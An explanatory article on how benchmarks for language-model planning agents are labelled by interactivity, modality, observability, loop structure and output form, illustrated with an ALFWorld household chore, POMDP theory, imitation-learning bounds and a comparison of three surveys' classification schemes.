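# How benchmarks for language-model planning agents are classified by interactivity, modality, observability, loop structure and output form

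## The five labels and the parts of a planning benchmark

In a language-model agent, a large language model, which is a program trained to predict text, chooses actions that other software carries out. The actions may be clicks on a web page, calls to a database or movements of a simulated robot. Planning is deciding which actions, in which order, will lead from the current situation to a goal. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025), a survey, gives five labels to each of the dozens of benchmarks it covers. The labels record whether the benchmark's environment is interactive, whether it is multimodal, how much of the environment the agent can observe, whether the task runs in an open or a closed loop, and what form of output the agent must return.

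A single household chore can show what all five labels mean. "Put a pan on the dining table" is a task in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated household built for training and testing agents. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another survey of planning benchmarks, uses the same chore to illustrate planning.

### The planning problem

Cao and colleagues define a planning problem as a tuple $(S, A, T, s^{init}, S^{goal})$. The environment is the real or simulated world that the agent's actions are meant to affect, and $S$ is the set of its possible states. A state is everything about the environment at one moment that matters for what happens next. $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent. The transition function $T: S \times A \rightarrow S$ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. The task begins in $s^{init}$, and $S^{goal}$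 contains every state that counts as success. A plan is a sequence of actions $\pi = (a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$ that leads from the initial state to a goal state. From $s_0 = s^{init}$, each action $a_i$ produces the next state $s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i)$, and the last state $s_n$ must be in $S^{goal}$.

Suppose the kitchen has a dining table, a stove with a pan on it, and a closed, empty cabinet, and the agent stands in the middle of the room with nothing in its hands. ALFWorld stores this kind of situation as a list of predicates, short formal statements such as closed(microwave), and an action changes the list. Opening the microwave, for example, replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave). The agent can complete the chore in four actions: go to the stove, take the pan, go to the dining table and put the pan down. Many states satisfy the goal, since the cabinet can end up open or closed,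 and many plans lead to one of those states. An agent that first goes to the cabinet and opens it takes two unnecessary actions, but its six-action plan still reaches the goal.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a sequence of actions can fail by leaving the transition function undefined for some pairs of state and action. A plan is executable if every action is possible when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. "Take the pan, go to the table, put the pan down" is not executable, because the agent is not yet at the stove. "Go to the stove, take the pan" is executable but not valid, because it does not end in a goal state.

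All of this assumes that an action has one definite result. If an action can have several results, as when a robot hand drops the pan one time in ten, the transition function must return probabilities over next states instead of a single state. Li and colleagues define it this way from the start.

### What a benchmark consists of

A planning benchmark has four parts: an environment, a task set, a harness and a scorer.

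ALFWorld's environment is a household with two interfaces, one that describes the rooms in text and one that renders them as images. Its task set has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets of 140 and 134 tasks. The smaller test set uses only rooms absent from training. There are six types of task. The pan task is an example of the simplest type, "pick and place"; others require the agent to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it somewhere.

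The harness is the software around the model that supplies observations (what the agent is shown of the state at each step), keeps the history and carries out actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, divides it into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks, records the attempts and grades them. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, treats an agent as a language model plus a harness of prompts, tools, memory and control logic. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together, which is easy to miss when a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

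Scorers differ mostly in whether they examine the trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, or only the state in which the attempt ended. The difference matters because agents can be wrong about their own success. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the airline's database contains no reservation. In the pan example, a scorer of final states checks whether the simulator places the pan on the table, regardless of what the agent reports. The most common summary of such checks is the task success rate, the share of whole tasks completed. Scorers that examine trajectories often report step accuracy instead, the share of steps at which the agent's action matches a reference action.

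### The labels defined

The captions to Cao and colleagues' tables define each label in a phrase or a sentence.

"Env" marks whether the dataset has an interactive, dynamic environment. In an interactive benchmark, the agent's action determines what it sees next. For example, opening a cabinet reveals what is inside. A recorded benchmark, often called offline or static, replays stored trajectories and compares the agent's choice at each step with the stored one. Recorded benchmarks and problems that exist only as written descriptions are both marked "no".

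"MM" marks whether the information exchanged is multimodal, meaning that observations combine more than one kind of data, usually text and images.

"Obs" takes one of two main values. If the observation contains the whole state, the environment is fully observable and the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. If the observation leaves out part of the state, the environment is partially observable and the standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds a set of possible observations $O$ and a function $Z: S \times A \rightarrow O$ that determines which one the agent receives. In the kitchen, $Z$ might return only what is visible from where the agent stands, so the pan stays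 hidden until the agent reaches the stove.

"Loop" is closed when the task requires multiple interactions with the environment, open when it does not, and "both" when a dataset contains tasks of each kind. In the body of the survey Cao and colleagues give formulas as well. An open-loop planner picks the whole sequence at once from the initial state,

$$\pi = \arg\max_{a_{0:n-1}} p_\theta(a_{0:n-1} \mid s_0),$$

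where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the sequence. A closed-loop planner picks each action after seeing every state so far:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a_i} p_\theta(a_i \mid s_{0:i}).$$

Under partial observability, the agent has only observations, so these take the place of the states. The caption and the formulas differ slightly, because the caption describes what the task requires and the formulas describe how the agent decides. An agent that knows from the outset where the pan is doesn't need to look again after its first action, but it still can.

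"Output" is a single action, a plan (a sequence of actions), code, or several of these.

Other authors use some of these terms differently. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a task "offline" when the agent must hand over a complete plan before anything happens. This is open-loop planning in the sense above and involves no recording. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of robotics benchmarks, uses "open-loop" only for scoring predictions on fixed inputs without executing anything. If an agent writes its whole plan for the pan at once and a simulator then executes it, the plan is open-loop for Cao and colleagues but not under that survey's definition.

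### One chore, five tests

The pan task can become at least five different tests, and their labels differ as follows.

| Test | Interactive | Multimodal | Observability | Loop | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written inventory | no | no | full | open | plan |
| Text kitchen | yes | no | partial | closed | action |
| Image kitchen | yes | yes | partial | closed | action |
| Recording | no | only with stored images | partial | nominally closed | action |
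| Program | yes | no | partial | closed if the program reads observations | code |

For the written inventory, the designer lists every object and its location, including the pan on the stove, and asks for the whole plan in one answer. A pass would show that the agent can order actions so that each is possible when its turn comes and the last one achieves the goal. It would not show whether the agent can search, because the inventory gives every object's location.

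The text kitchen is the version of ALFWorld that most language-model agents use. The opening message names the furniture but not what is on or in it. The agent learns that the cabinet is closed by going to it, and that it is empty by opening it. It finds the pan only when it tries the stove. An impossible action produces the reply "Nothing happens", and the attempt continues. A pass would show that the agent can find the pan as well as move it, which requires some record of where it has already looked.

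In the image kitchen, the agent sees the same room as pictures from its own viewpoint, so a pass would also show that it can recognise a pan by sight. The actions may change too, because ALFWorld's visual simulator accepts small physical movements, such as a step ahead or a turn to the left, and "go to the stove" takes many of them. A failure might then have more to do with steering than with seeing or planning. Shridhar and colleagues dealt with this by giving their agent a controller that computes a route and follows it without looking between steps. The agent looks again after each trip between pieces of furniture but not during the trip, so whether its loop is labelled closed or open depends on what counts as an action.

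To make the recording, a person does the chore once while software stores each observation and action. The tested agent then receives the trajectory up to some point and has to name the next action. A pass would show that the agent agrees with the person at that point, given the person's earlier steps, but not that it could finish the chore by itself. An agent could also fail the test and still be able to do the chore. If the person went straight to the stove and the agent proposes the cabinet, the scorer counts an error, even though the agent's route would also have ended with the pan on the table. Cao and colleagues mark recorded web sessions as closed-loop, presumably because the underlying tasks take many steps, but the recorded person's actions, not the agent's, determine what the agent sees at each step.

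EgoPlan-Bench is an existing test of this general kind. Li and colleagues describe it as next-action prediction from first-person video, with about 3,400 question-and-answer pairs checked by people. It also matters who made the recording. *ALFRED* (2019), the dataset ALFWorld builds on, contains 8,055 demonstrations generated by a planning program with access to metadata that the tested agent does not get. If the task involves a pan, the metadata gives the program the pan's location, so it has no reason to search the cabinets. An agent without the metadata may need to search them, and comparing its choices with the program's would penalise it for doing so.

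In the last test, the agent writes a program. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer ALFWorld tasks with a Python function divided into subgoals, each ending in a check that the subgoal has been met. For the pan task, a program might visit each piece of furniture until a pan comes into view, then pick it up and carry it to the table. A pass would show that the agent can anticipate the situations it might encounter and write instructions for each.

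The loop label is hard to apply to programs. The model answers once, as in open-loop planning, but the program it writes can choose later actions based on what it observes. *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) had models write household programs with such checks. For example, before grabbing the salmon, a program checks that the robot is close to it and, if not, has the robot find it first. In simulation, the checks used the current state, so the plans ran closed-loop. The researchers left out the checks on a physical robot arm, citing real-world uncertainty, so those plans ran open-loop.

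### Environment and protocol

Interactivity, observability and modality are properties of the environment, while loop and output form are properties of the protocol, the rules about when the agent must answer and in what form. The tuples above can be used to tell the two apart fairly cleanly. Changing what the agent is shown changes the observation function $Z$, and therefore the POMDP. Asking for the whole plan at once leaves the tuple unchanged, as does asking for a program whose commands come from the same action set $A$.

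A harness can therefore change the loop and the output form without changing the kitchen. Sun and colleagues define several ways to do this in a text environment. The agent can fix its plan from the goal and the first observation and never revisit it, in which case it has to guess that the pan in the text kitchen is on the stove. It can also keep the original plan but alter the next action in response to what it sees, or rewrite the whole remainder of the plan. The replanning interval, which is the number of actions carried out before the agent plans again, describes the range of settings between planning once and planning at every step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues apply this separation of task and harness by running one hidden task model under two protocols. In the first, the agent returns a complete plan from a written brief. In the second, it works step by step through tools, some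 of which only inspect the state while others change it.

The reverse experiment, changing the agent while keeping the environment fixed, needs the same separation. Rodionov includes the task description, the meaning of actions, the format of observations and the rules for ending an attempt in the environment's specification, holds them fixed when comparing agents, and treats a change to any of them as a new version of the environment. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) keep four environments fixed, including ALFRED, and swap the agent's memory, reasoning and other modules in and out. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), from the same institute as Cao and colleagues, describe environments by eight attributes in a later survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. The attributes include observability and modality but not loop or output form.

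The boundary is less clear in a running system, because a harness also sits between the environment and the model. When Shridhar and colleagues put their agent in the image kitchen, an object detector turned each picture into a sentence listing what was on the table, and the part of the agent that chose actions read only that sentence. The benchmark is still multimodal because the simulator supplies images, but that agent's score is not evidence that a language model can plan from pictures. Similarly, a harness that keeps notes on every cupboard makes the agent better informed without making the kitchen fully observable.

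Anyone with a live environment, such as a kitchen, can record a trajectory and turn it into a next-action test. A harness can't rebuild the live environment from that recording, which doesn't show what would have happened after actions the person never took.

The five labels do not capture some differences between tests. *NeSyPr* (2025) modified ALFWorld so that observations and actions are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for objects, facts and the effects of actions. Both versions use text, so they have the same modality label, even though reading predicates is a different task from reading English. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues more broadly that three prominent PDDL-based benchmarks (PlanBench, AutoPlanBench and ACPBench-Hard) differ mainly in how they present the formal problem to the model and much less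 in their underlying notion of planning.

Benchmarks also differ in how they penalize mistakes. An agent that tries to take the pan from across the room loses one step in ALFWorld and can try again. In the step-by-step protocol of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, an inapplicable action ends the attempt. Their protocol also limits the number of calls to 20 or three times the length of the shortest valid plan, whichever is larger. A four-action chore like the pan would have a limit of 20 calls, including every look around the kitchen.

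## What planning theory says each label can reveal

The text kitchen, where the agent has to find the pan, looks harder than the written inventory, where it only has to put its actions in order. A mathematical theory of planning that predates language models can be used to calculate how much harder it is and to find the cases where the difference disappears. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought much of this theory from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its definitions are more general than those of Cao and colleagues because they allow both actions and observations to be unreliable.

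### States and beliefs

In an MDP, as Kaelbling and colleagues define it, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy tells the agent which action to take in each state, and the best policy maximises the expected total reward. With $t$ steps left, the highest total the agent can expect from state $s$ is

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big].$$

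Benchmarks usually count successes, and the same formula covers this case. If the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches a goal state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the expected total reward is the probability of success. The task success rate estimates that probability.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the observation function $Z(s',a,o)$ gives the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Different states can produce the same observation. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation acts the same way in all of those states, and it needs memory to do better.

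Kaelbling and colleagues divide such an agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to each state, and a policy chooses actions on the basis of $b$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the estimator computes a new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor $Z$ gives more weight to states in which the observation is more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

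Their worked example is a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the other three, which look identical. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is. If the agent tries to move east and does not see the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After a second attempt without seeing the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is probably at the east end and should turn round, although that square looks the same as the first two.

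A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the current state, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. On a benchmark labelled partially observable, an agent can fail because it lost track of what it had learned or because it kept track but chose badly. A harness that lists the cupboards already found empty does part of this tracking for the agent, so a pass with that harness is weaker evidence about the model's memory.

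Planning theory has no separate term for modality. Observations can be sentences, images or both, and only how well they distinguish one state from another matters. If a picture and a description of a kitchen carry the same information, an ideal planner succeeds equally often with either. If a real model then does worse with the picture, the likely cause is how it processes images, since the planning problem is the same. This condition is hard to meet, however, because a model given a description that names the pan doesn't have to recognise it, as it would in a picture.

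### The value of feedback

In a closed loop, decisions are functions of information, as Carpentier puts it in course slides on stochastic optimisation. Kaelbling and colleagues draw a closed-loop policy as a tree. The top node holds the first action, one branch for each possible observation leads to a second action, and so on. An open-loop plan is the special case in which all the branches are the same. Every open-loop plan is therefore also a closed-loop policy, and the best member of the larger set can't be worse than the best member of the smaller one. For two actions the comparison is

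$$\max_{a_0} \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a_0) \max_{a_1} q(a_0,o,a_1) \;\geq\; \max_{a_0,\,a_1} \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a_0)\, q(a_0,o,a_1),$$

where $q$ is the probability of success given both actions and the observation between them. On the left, the agent picks the second action after seeing $o$. On the right, it has to pick one second action for every $o$. The left side minus the right side is the value of feedback.

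Now suppose a pan is equally likely to be in any of three closed cupboards, and the agent can reach all of them without walking. Opening a cupboard uses one action, and so does taking the pan. Trying to take a pan that isn't there wastes an action but does no other harm. The agent can use four actions in total.

An open-loop agent must spend two actions on each cupboard it tries, one to open it and one to take whatever is inside. Four actions cover two of the three cupboards, so its best plan succeeds with probability 2/3. A closed-loop agent opens cupboards until it sees the pan, then takes it. This takes three actions on average and four at most, so it always succeeds. The value of feedback is the difference in success probability, 1/3. If the task description gives the pan's location, an open-loop agent needs only two actions and feedback adds nothing.

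The result also depends on the action limit, which none of the five labels records:

| Actions allowed | Best open-loop plan | Best closed-loop policy | Value of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two actions, the agent has no time to use what it sees. With six, it can open all three cupboards and reach into each one without looking. The penalty for mistakes matters too. Under a rule like the one Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use, an inapplicable action ends the attempt, so an agent that reached into an empty cupboard would fail. The best open-loop plan would then succeed with probability 1/3 however many actions it had, while the closed-loop agent would still need at most four.

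### When feedback has no value

An ideal planner gains nothing from feedback exactly when some fixed sequence of actions does as well as the best policy. This is usually because the starting state is known and each action has only one possible result. Kaelbling and colleagues note that such a plan needs no feedback during execution, because the agent can calculate every later state in advance. This setting is called classical planning, and the written inventory is an example of it.

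The six-action plan that empties all three cupboards works wherever the pan is, so the agent doesn't need to know its location. Planning researchers call this a conformant plan. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a related class of "completely unobservable" problems, in which the agent receives no observations and looks for a sequence of actions that is likely to succeed anyway. A contingent plan branches on what the agent observes, for example by opening the second cupboard if the first is empty. The closed-loop policy in the four-action version is a contingent plan.

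The observability label doesn't settle whether a benchmark rewards the use of feedback. A kitchen can be partially observable only because the agent can't see inside a drawer that is irrelevant to the task. A fully observable kitchen can still reward feedback if actions are unreliable. If a robot hand drops a pan, an agent that sees this can pick the pan up again, while a fixed plan moves on to the step of putting the pan down, even though the hand is empty. A fixed plan could include a second grasp, but only if grasping twice does no harm.

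Gathering information can also lose an agent more reward than it gains. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly only 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door has an expected value of −45. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure it is there, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected value of −6.5. Hearing it on the left a second time raises the agent's confidence to about 97% and the expected value to about +6.7. In the long-run version of the problem, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises to five.

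An open-loop agent gains nothing from listening, because it chooses a door before it hears anything. Nor does it gain from any other benchmark action that only inspects the environment. If such actions count towards a call limit, a closed-loop agent has to judge when another inspection is worth using a call, so the benchmark tests that judgement as well as search.

### What each output form can express

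Theory also applies to the output label, because some forms of answer can't express the best plan. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the main plan structures and the problems each is enough for. A sequence of actions is enough when the starting state is known and actions are deterministic. When observations matter and the number of steps is limited, a branching plan can represent the best behaviour. A task with no fixed end may need a plan with loops, and for some such tasks no finite diagram of actions and observations is enough, because the agent has to count. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that "in the limit, a plan is actually a program".

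In the four-action kitchen, a benchmark that accepts only a sequence of actions limits every agent to 2/3, however well it plans. Accepting code removes this limit if the code can read observations and branch on them. So does asking for a single action after each observation, since the agent can then follow any policy tree one node at a time. But the agent never has to write the tree down, so passing doesn't show that it had worked out in advance what to do if the first cupboard were empty.

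There can be far more policy trees than open-loop plans. With six possible actions (open or take, at each of three cupboards) and two possible observations (pan or no pan), there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ open-loop plans of four actions. A policy tree of the same depth has 15 nodes, so there are $6^{15}$ possible trees, about 470 billion. Most are useless, but their number is partly why it can be attractive to plan in an open loop and replan when something unexpected happens.

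### Why step accuracy does not fix task success

A recorded benchmark measures step accuracy, and converting that into a rate of completed tasks requires assumptions about errors. For example, if an agent chooses the right action 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any single error causes the task to fail, the agent completes a 20-step task with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

Both assumptions matter a great deal. If the agent makes the same mistake at the same step of every task, such as never confirming a purchase, its step accuracy is still 95%, but it completes no tasks. If it instead gets every step wrong in one task out of twenty and every step right in the others, it completes 95% of tasks.

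Recovery can raise the success rate further. Suppose errors are again independent, but each one only wastes a step, as when an agent opens the wrong drawer. The agent then succeeds 91% of the time with a limit of 22 steps instead of 20, and 99.9% of the time with a limit of 25.

Step accuracy can also be low when the agent makes no errors and completes every task. If three actions are equally good at every step and the agent chooses evenly among them, it matches the recording a third of the time. Such ties occur in the kitchen whenever several unopened cupboards are equally likely to contain the pan.

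So far the calculations have assumed that the agent's error rate is the same wherever it finds itself. A recording offers no way to check this, because it contains only the states that the recorded person or program reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied the consequences for imitation learning, in which a learner trains on an expert's demonstrations and then acts alone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the main result. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert's policy $\pi^*$ in states the expert visits. Let $J$ be the total expected cost over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Then

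$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

$T$ is squared because the agent has up to $T$ opportunities to leave the expert's path, and each departure can spoil up to $T$ remaining steps. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned its policy, so it also covers a language model scored against a recording, with $\epsilon$ equal to one minus its step accuracy. For a step accuracy of 95% and 20 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 20, which is the highest cost possible, so the theorem doesn't rule out complete failure.

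The quadratic growth in the proof can actually occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a predictor receives the correct previous output while it is being scored, but its own previous output when it runs alone. The formula they quote fits a sequence in which one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses the first. With a 5% chance of a slip at each of 20 outputs, the predictor gets one output wrong on average when it receives the correct previous outputs, and about six when it receives its own. Scoring an agent on a recorded web session resembles the first case, because the history always comes from the person who was recorded.

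The bound is tighter when researchers measure errors in the states that the agent itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one departure from the expert's choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. Opening a wrong cupboard might add one or two actions. With $u = 2$ and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls from 20 to 2. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound does not improve.

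Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training procedure that lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. A benchmark could score agents similarly, with a person or a planning program judging the tested agent's choices in the states it reaches. Producing those states would require a live environment, and the main convenience of a recording is that it doesn't need one.

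Some agents cannot copy the expert even in principle, because they see less than the expert or have different actions available. Such an agent has to make some mistakes, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that interaction with the environment is then necessary. An agent learning from ALFRED's demonstrations is in a similar position, because the planning program that produced them had more information than the agent does.

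### A bound for recorded benchmarks

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, connect recorded scores to live success for agents that operate websites and phone apps through their graphical interfaces. Their bound accounts for two of the problems above, unfamiliar states and several valid actions. It uses four quantities besides the number of steps $H$:

- $J(\pi)$ is the probability that the agent completes the task live.
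- $M_{\text{off}}(\pi)$ is its recorded score, the average probability it gives to the demonstrated action.
- $\bar{\eta}_\pi$ is the average probability it gives to other valid actions, which the recorded score counts as wrong.
- $C(\pi)$ measures how far the agent's own states differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between the probability that the agent is in a state at that step and the state's share of the recording.

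The bound is

$$J(\pi) \geq 1 - H \cdot C(\pi) \cdot \big(1 - M_{\text{off}}(\pi) - \bar{\eta}_\pi\big).$$

The proof starts from the expression in brackets, which is the agent's rate of invalid actions in recorded states. Multiplying it by $C(\pi)$ gives an upper limit on that rate at any step of a live attempt. The probability of at least one invalid action in $H$ steps is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which gives the factor $H$. If every failed attempt contains an invalid action, the probability of failure is also at most this sum.

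That last condition is one of two assumptions. It is reasonable if the agent has plenty of time, but an action limit can break it. In the kitchen with three actions, even the best agent fails a third of the time, although every cupboard it opens is a sensible choice given what it knows. The other assumption is that the agent never enters a state absent from the recording. An agent breaks it as soon as it opens a cupboard that no recorded person opened, and from then on the recording doesn't show how the agent would behave.

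Even when both assumptions hold, the bound is often too loose to use. Yang and colleagues handle partial observability by treating the agent's history as part of the state, so a given state can occur at only one step. If every recorded attempt has 20 steps, each step's states make up a twentieth of the recording, so $C(\pi)$ is at least 20, even for an agent that reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly. The bound therefore multiplies the rate of invalid actions by at least 400, the same $T^2$ factor as in the imitation-learning result. With a recorded score of 95% and no valid alternatives, the right-hand side is at most $1 - 20 \times 20 \times 0.05 = -19$, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee any success, the rate of invalid actions would have to be below one in 400.

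The theorem is more useful for explaining how comparing agents by recorded scores can go wrong. Yang and colleagues construct a case with a single decision and three possible actions: the demonstrated one, a valid alternative and an invalid one. One agent chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and a second with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent has a higher recorded score, at 0.4 against 0.2, but a lower true success rate, at 0.5 against 0.9. The case involves no unfamiliar states or accumulated errors, so the ranking reverses only because the recorded score doesn't count the valid alternative.

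When a task has one step and one valid action, and the test cases are representative, this problem disappears and the recorded score is the success rate. Locating a named button on a screenshot is close to that case. For longer tasks, Yang and colleagues show that a training penalty for moving away from a reference model limits both $C(\pi)$ and $\bar{\eta}_\pi$, as long as the reference model stays close to the demonstrations. This suggests that recorded scores are safer for comparing successive versions of one agent than for comparing agents with different habits. How closely recorded and live scores agree in practice has to be measured. A live benchmark doesn't need these assumptions because it estimates $J(\pi)$ directly.

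### Ideal planners and real models

Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as finding the best way to behave "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and of the rewards. Language models rarely have such a model, and they don't reliably find the best plan even when they do. The value of feedback is a property of the task, so a particular agent may gain more or less from feedback than that value.

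Feedback can help a language model correct its own errors, even in the version of the kitchen where the pan's location is known and feedback should be worth nothing. Suppose the model forgets, one time in five, to open the cupboard before taking the pan. If it has to submit a fixed plan, it succeeds 80% of the time. If it acts step by step with a few actions to spare, it can read the reply "Nothing happens", open the cupboard and try again. If it always notices the mistake, it succeeds every time, a gain of 20 points. Experiments on replanning in static scenes can measure such gains.

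One can fit this case into the theory by treating the agent's uncertainty about the rules as uncertainty about the state. An agent uncertain whether cupboards need opening is then in a partially observable environment, even if it can see every object. But the benchmark's label describes the environment as its designer knows it, so two models with different knowledge of kitchens would face different problems under the same label.

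The inequality between closed and open loops compares the best policy of each kind, so it can also fail for a real agent. A model that performs poorly with a long history of observations may do worse choosing actions step by step than following a plan it made at the start.

A difference between a model's open-loop and closed-loop scores therefore combines the value of feedback in the task, the model's ability to correct itself and any harm from the longer history. In a task as small as the three cupboards, researchers can calculate the value of feedback and subtract it. This calculation is much harder for larger tasks. In 1998, the exact algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical at about 15 states and 15 observations, although approximate methods gave them a very good solution to a hallway problem with 89 states. A more practical check is to include tasks with a known start,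 definite results and a generous action limit. The ideal value of feedback in these tasks is zero, so any gain from a closed loop must come from the agent's own limitations.

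## How published surveys label benchmarks and where they disagree

The labels for the three-cupboard task follow from its states, actions and action limit, which are all written down. For most other benchmarks, someone has to read the paper and code and decide which labels apply. Three surveys from 2025 and 2026 contain tables of these labels, and they sometimes label the same benchmark differently.

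### A textbook list and three schemes

Computer scientists classified environments by their properties long before language models could act in them. Recent editions of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, list seven properties. An environment can be fully or partially observable, contain one agent or several, and respond to actions predictably or unpredictably. Decisions can be independent of each other or affect later ones. The environment can stay the same while the agent thinks (static) or change in the meantime (dynamic). Time, states and actions can be discrete or continuous. The agent may know the environment's rules or have to learn them. The list describes the problem an agent faces rather than the program that solves it, and it doesn't include loop structure or output form.

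*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, February 2025) uses three of these properties: observability, number of agents and determinism. It adds the domain, the evaluation metric and the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent has to plan. It gives BabyAI, a grid of rooms, as an example of partial observability, because the agent sees only the objects in its field of view and has to remember the rest. It gives some games built with TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, as examples of non-determinism, because the command "go down" works only 75% of the time. The survey describes a short-horizon task as one that takes "a small number of steps" but gives no figure to separate short from long, so two careful readers could easily disagree about a task of 15 steps.

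Cao and colleagues followed in May 2025 with their five labels. Their text also distinguishes high-level planning, which divides a task into subtasks, from low-level planning, which fills in the actions for each subtask, but their tables have no column for this distinction. The omission matters because whether an agent acts in a closed loop can depend on the level at which one counts actions. In ALFWorld, for example, a controller walks the agent to the stove without using new observations. The "Env" label also combines two properties, since it marks environments that are both interactive and dynamic. A web shop that waits for the agent's next click is interactive but, in Russell and Norvig's sense, static.

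The 2026 survey by Li, Jin and colleagues classifies environments by eight pairs of attributes. Four are close to the textbook's: observability, determinism, number of agents, and discrete or continuous actions. A fifth is modality, and a sixth separates symbolic environments, in which program code computes the next state, from neural ones, in which a trained network predicts it. The last two are online or offline and open-loop or closed-loop. The survey leaves out output form, presumably because it is about environments.

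The schemes overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. In the table below, "defined only" means the survey defines a property but has no column for it.

| Property | February 2025 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | yes | yes | yes |
| Interactive or recorded | no | yes | yes |
| Modality | no | yes | yes |
| Open or closed loop | no | yes | defined only |
| Output form | no | yes | no |
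| Determinism | yes | no | defined only |
| Number of agents | yes | no | yes |
| Discrete or continuous actions | no | no | yes |
| Symbolic or neural | no | no | defined only |
| High-level or low-level | no | defined only | no |
| Horizon | yes | no | no |
| Metric | yes | yes | no |

Observability is the only property with a column in all three surveys. Only the oldest has a column for determinism, although the value of feedback depends heavily on whether actions are deterministic. A reader who wants to know if a benchmark rewards replanning therefore has to combine two surveys, and the later tables don't cover benchmarks that appeared after February 2025.

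The surveys also use the word "nondeterministic" differently. Aghzal and colleagues use it for random results, as in the TextWorld example. Li, Jin and colleagues also apply it when the transition function is too difficult to obtain or model, and give the open web as an example. By that usage, a web page might respond to a given click the same way every time and still count as nondeterministic because nobody can write down the rule. Russell and Norvig treat randomness and unknown rules as separate properties. The distinction matters for testing because repeating an attempt many times averages out random results but doesn't make an unknown rule any easier to discover.

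### Which labels occur together

The five labels from May 2025 allow $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 48$ combinations if each has a single value, and a few of these recur throughout the tables. Live websites, such as the self-hosted working sites in WebArena, and simulated homes are usually interactive, partially observable and closed-loop, with single actions as output. In workflow datasets such as TaskBench and TaskLAMA, the agent gets a written request and must divide the job into steps. Cao and colleagues mark these as fully observable and open-loop, with a plan as output. Recorded sessions on phones and websites, such as those in Mind2Web and AndroidControl, form another group.

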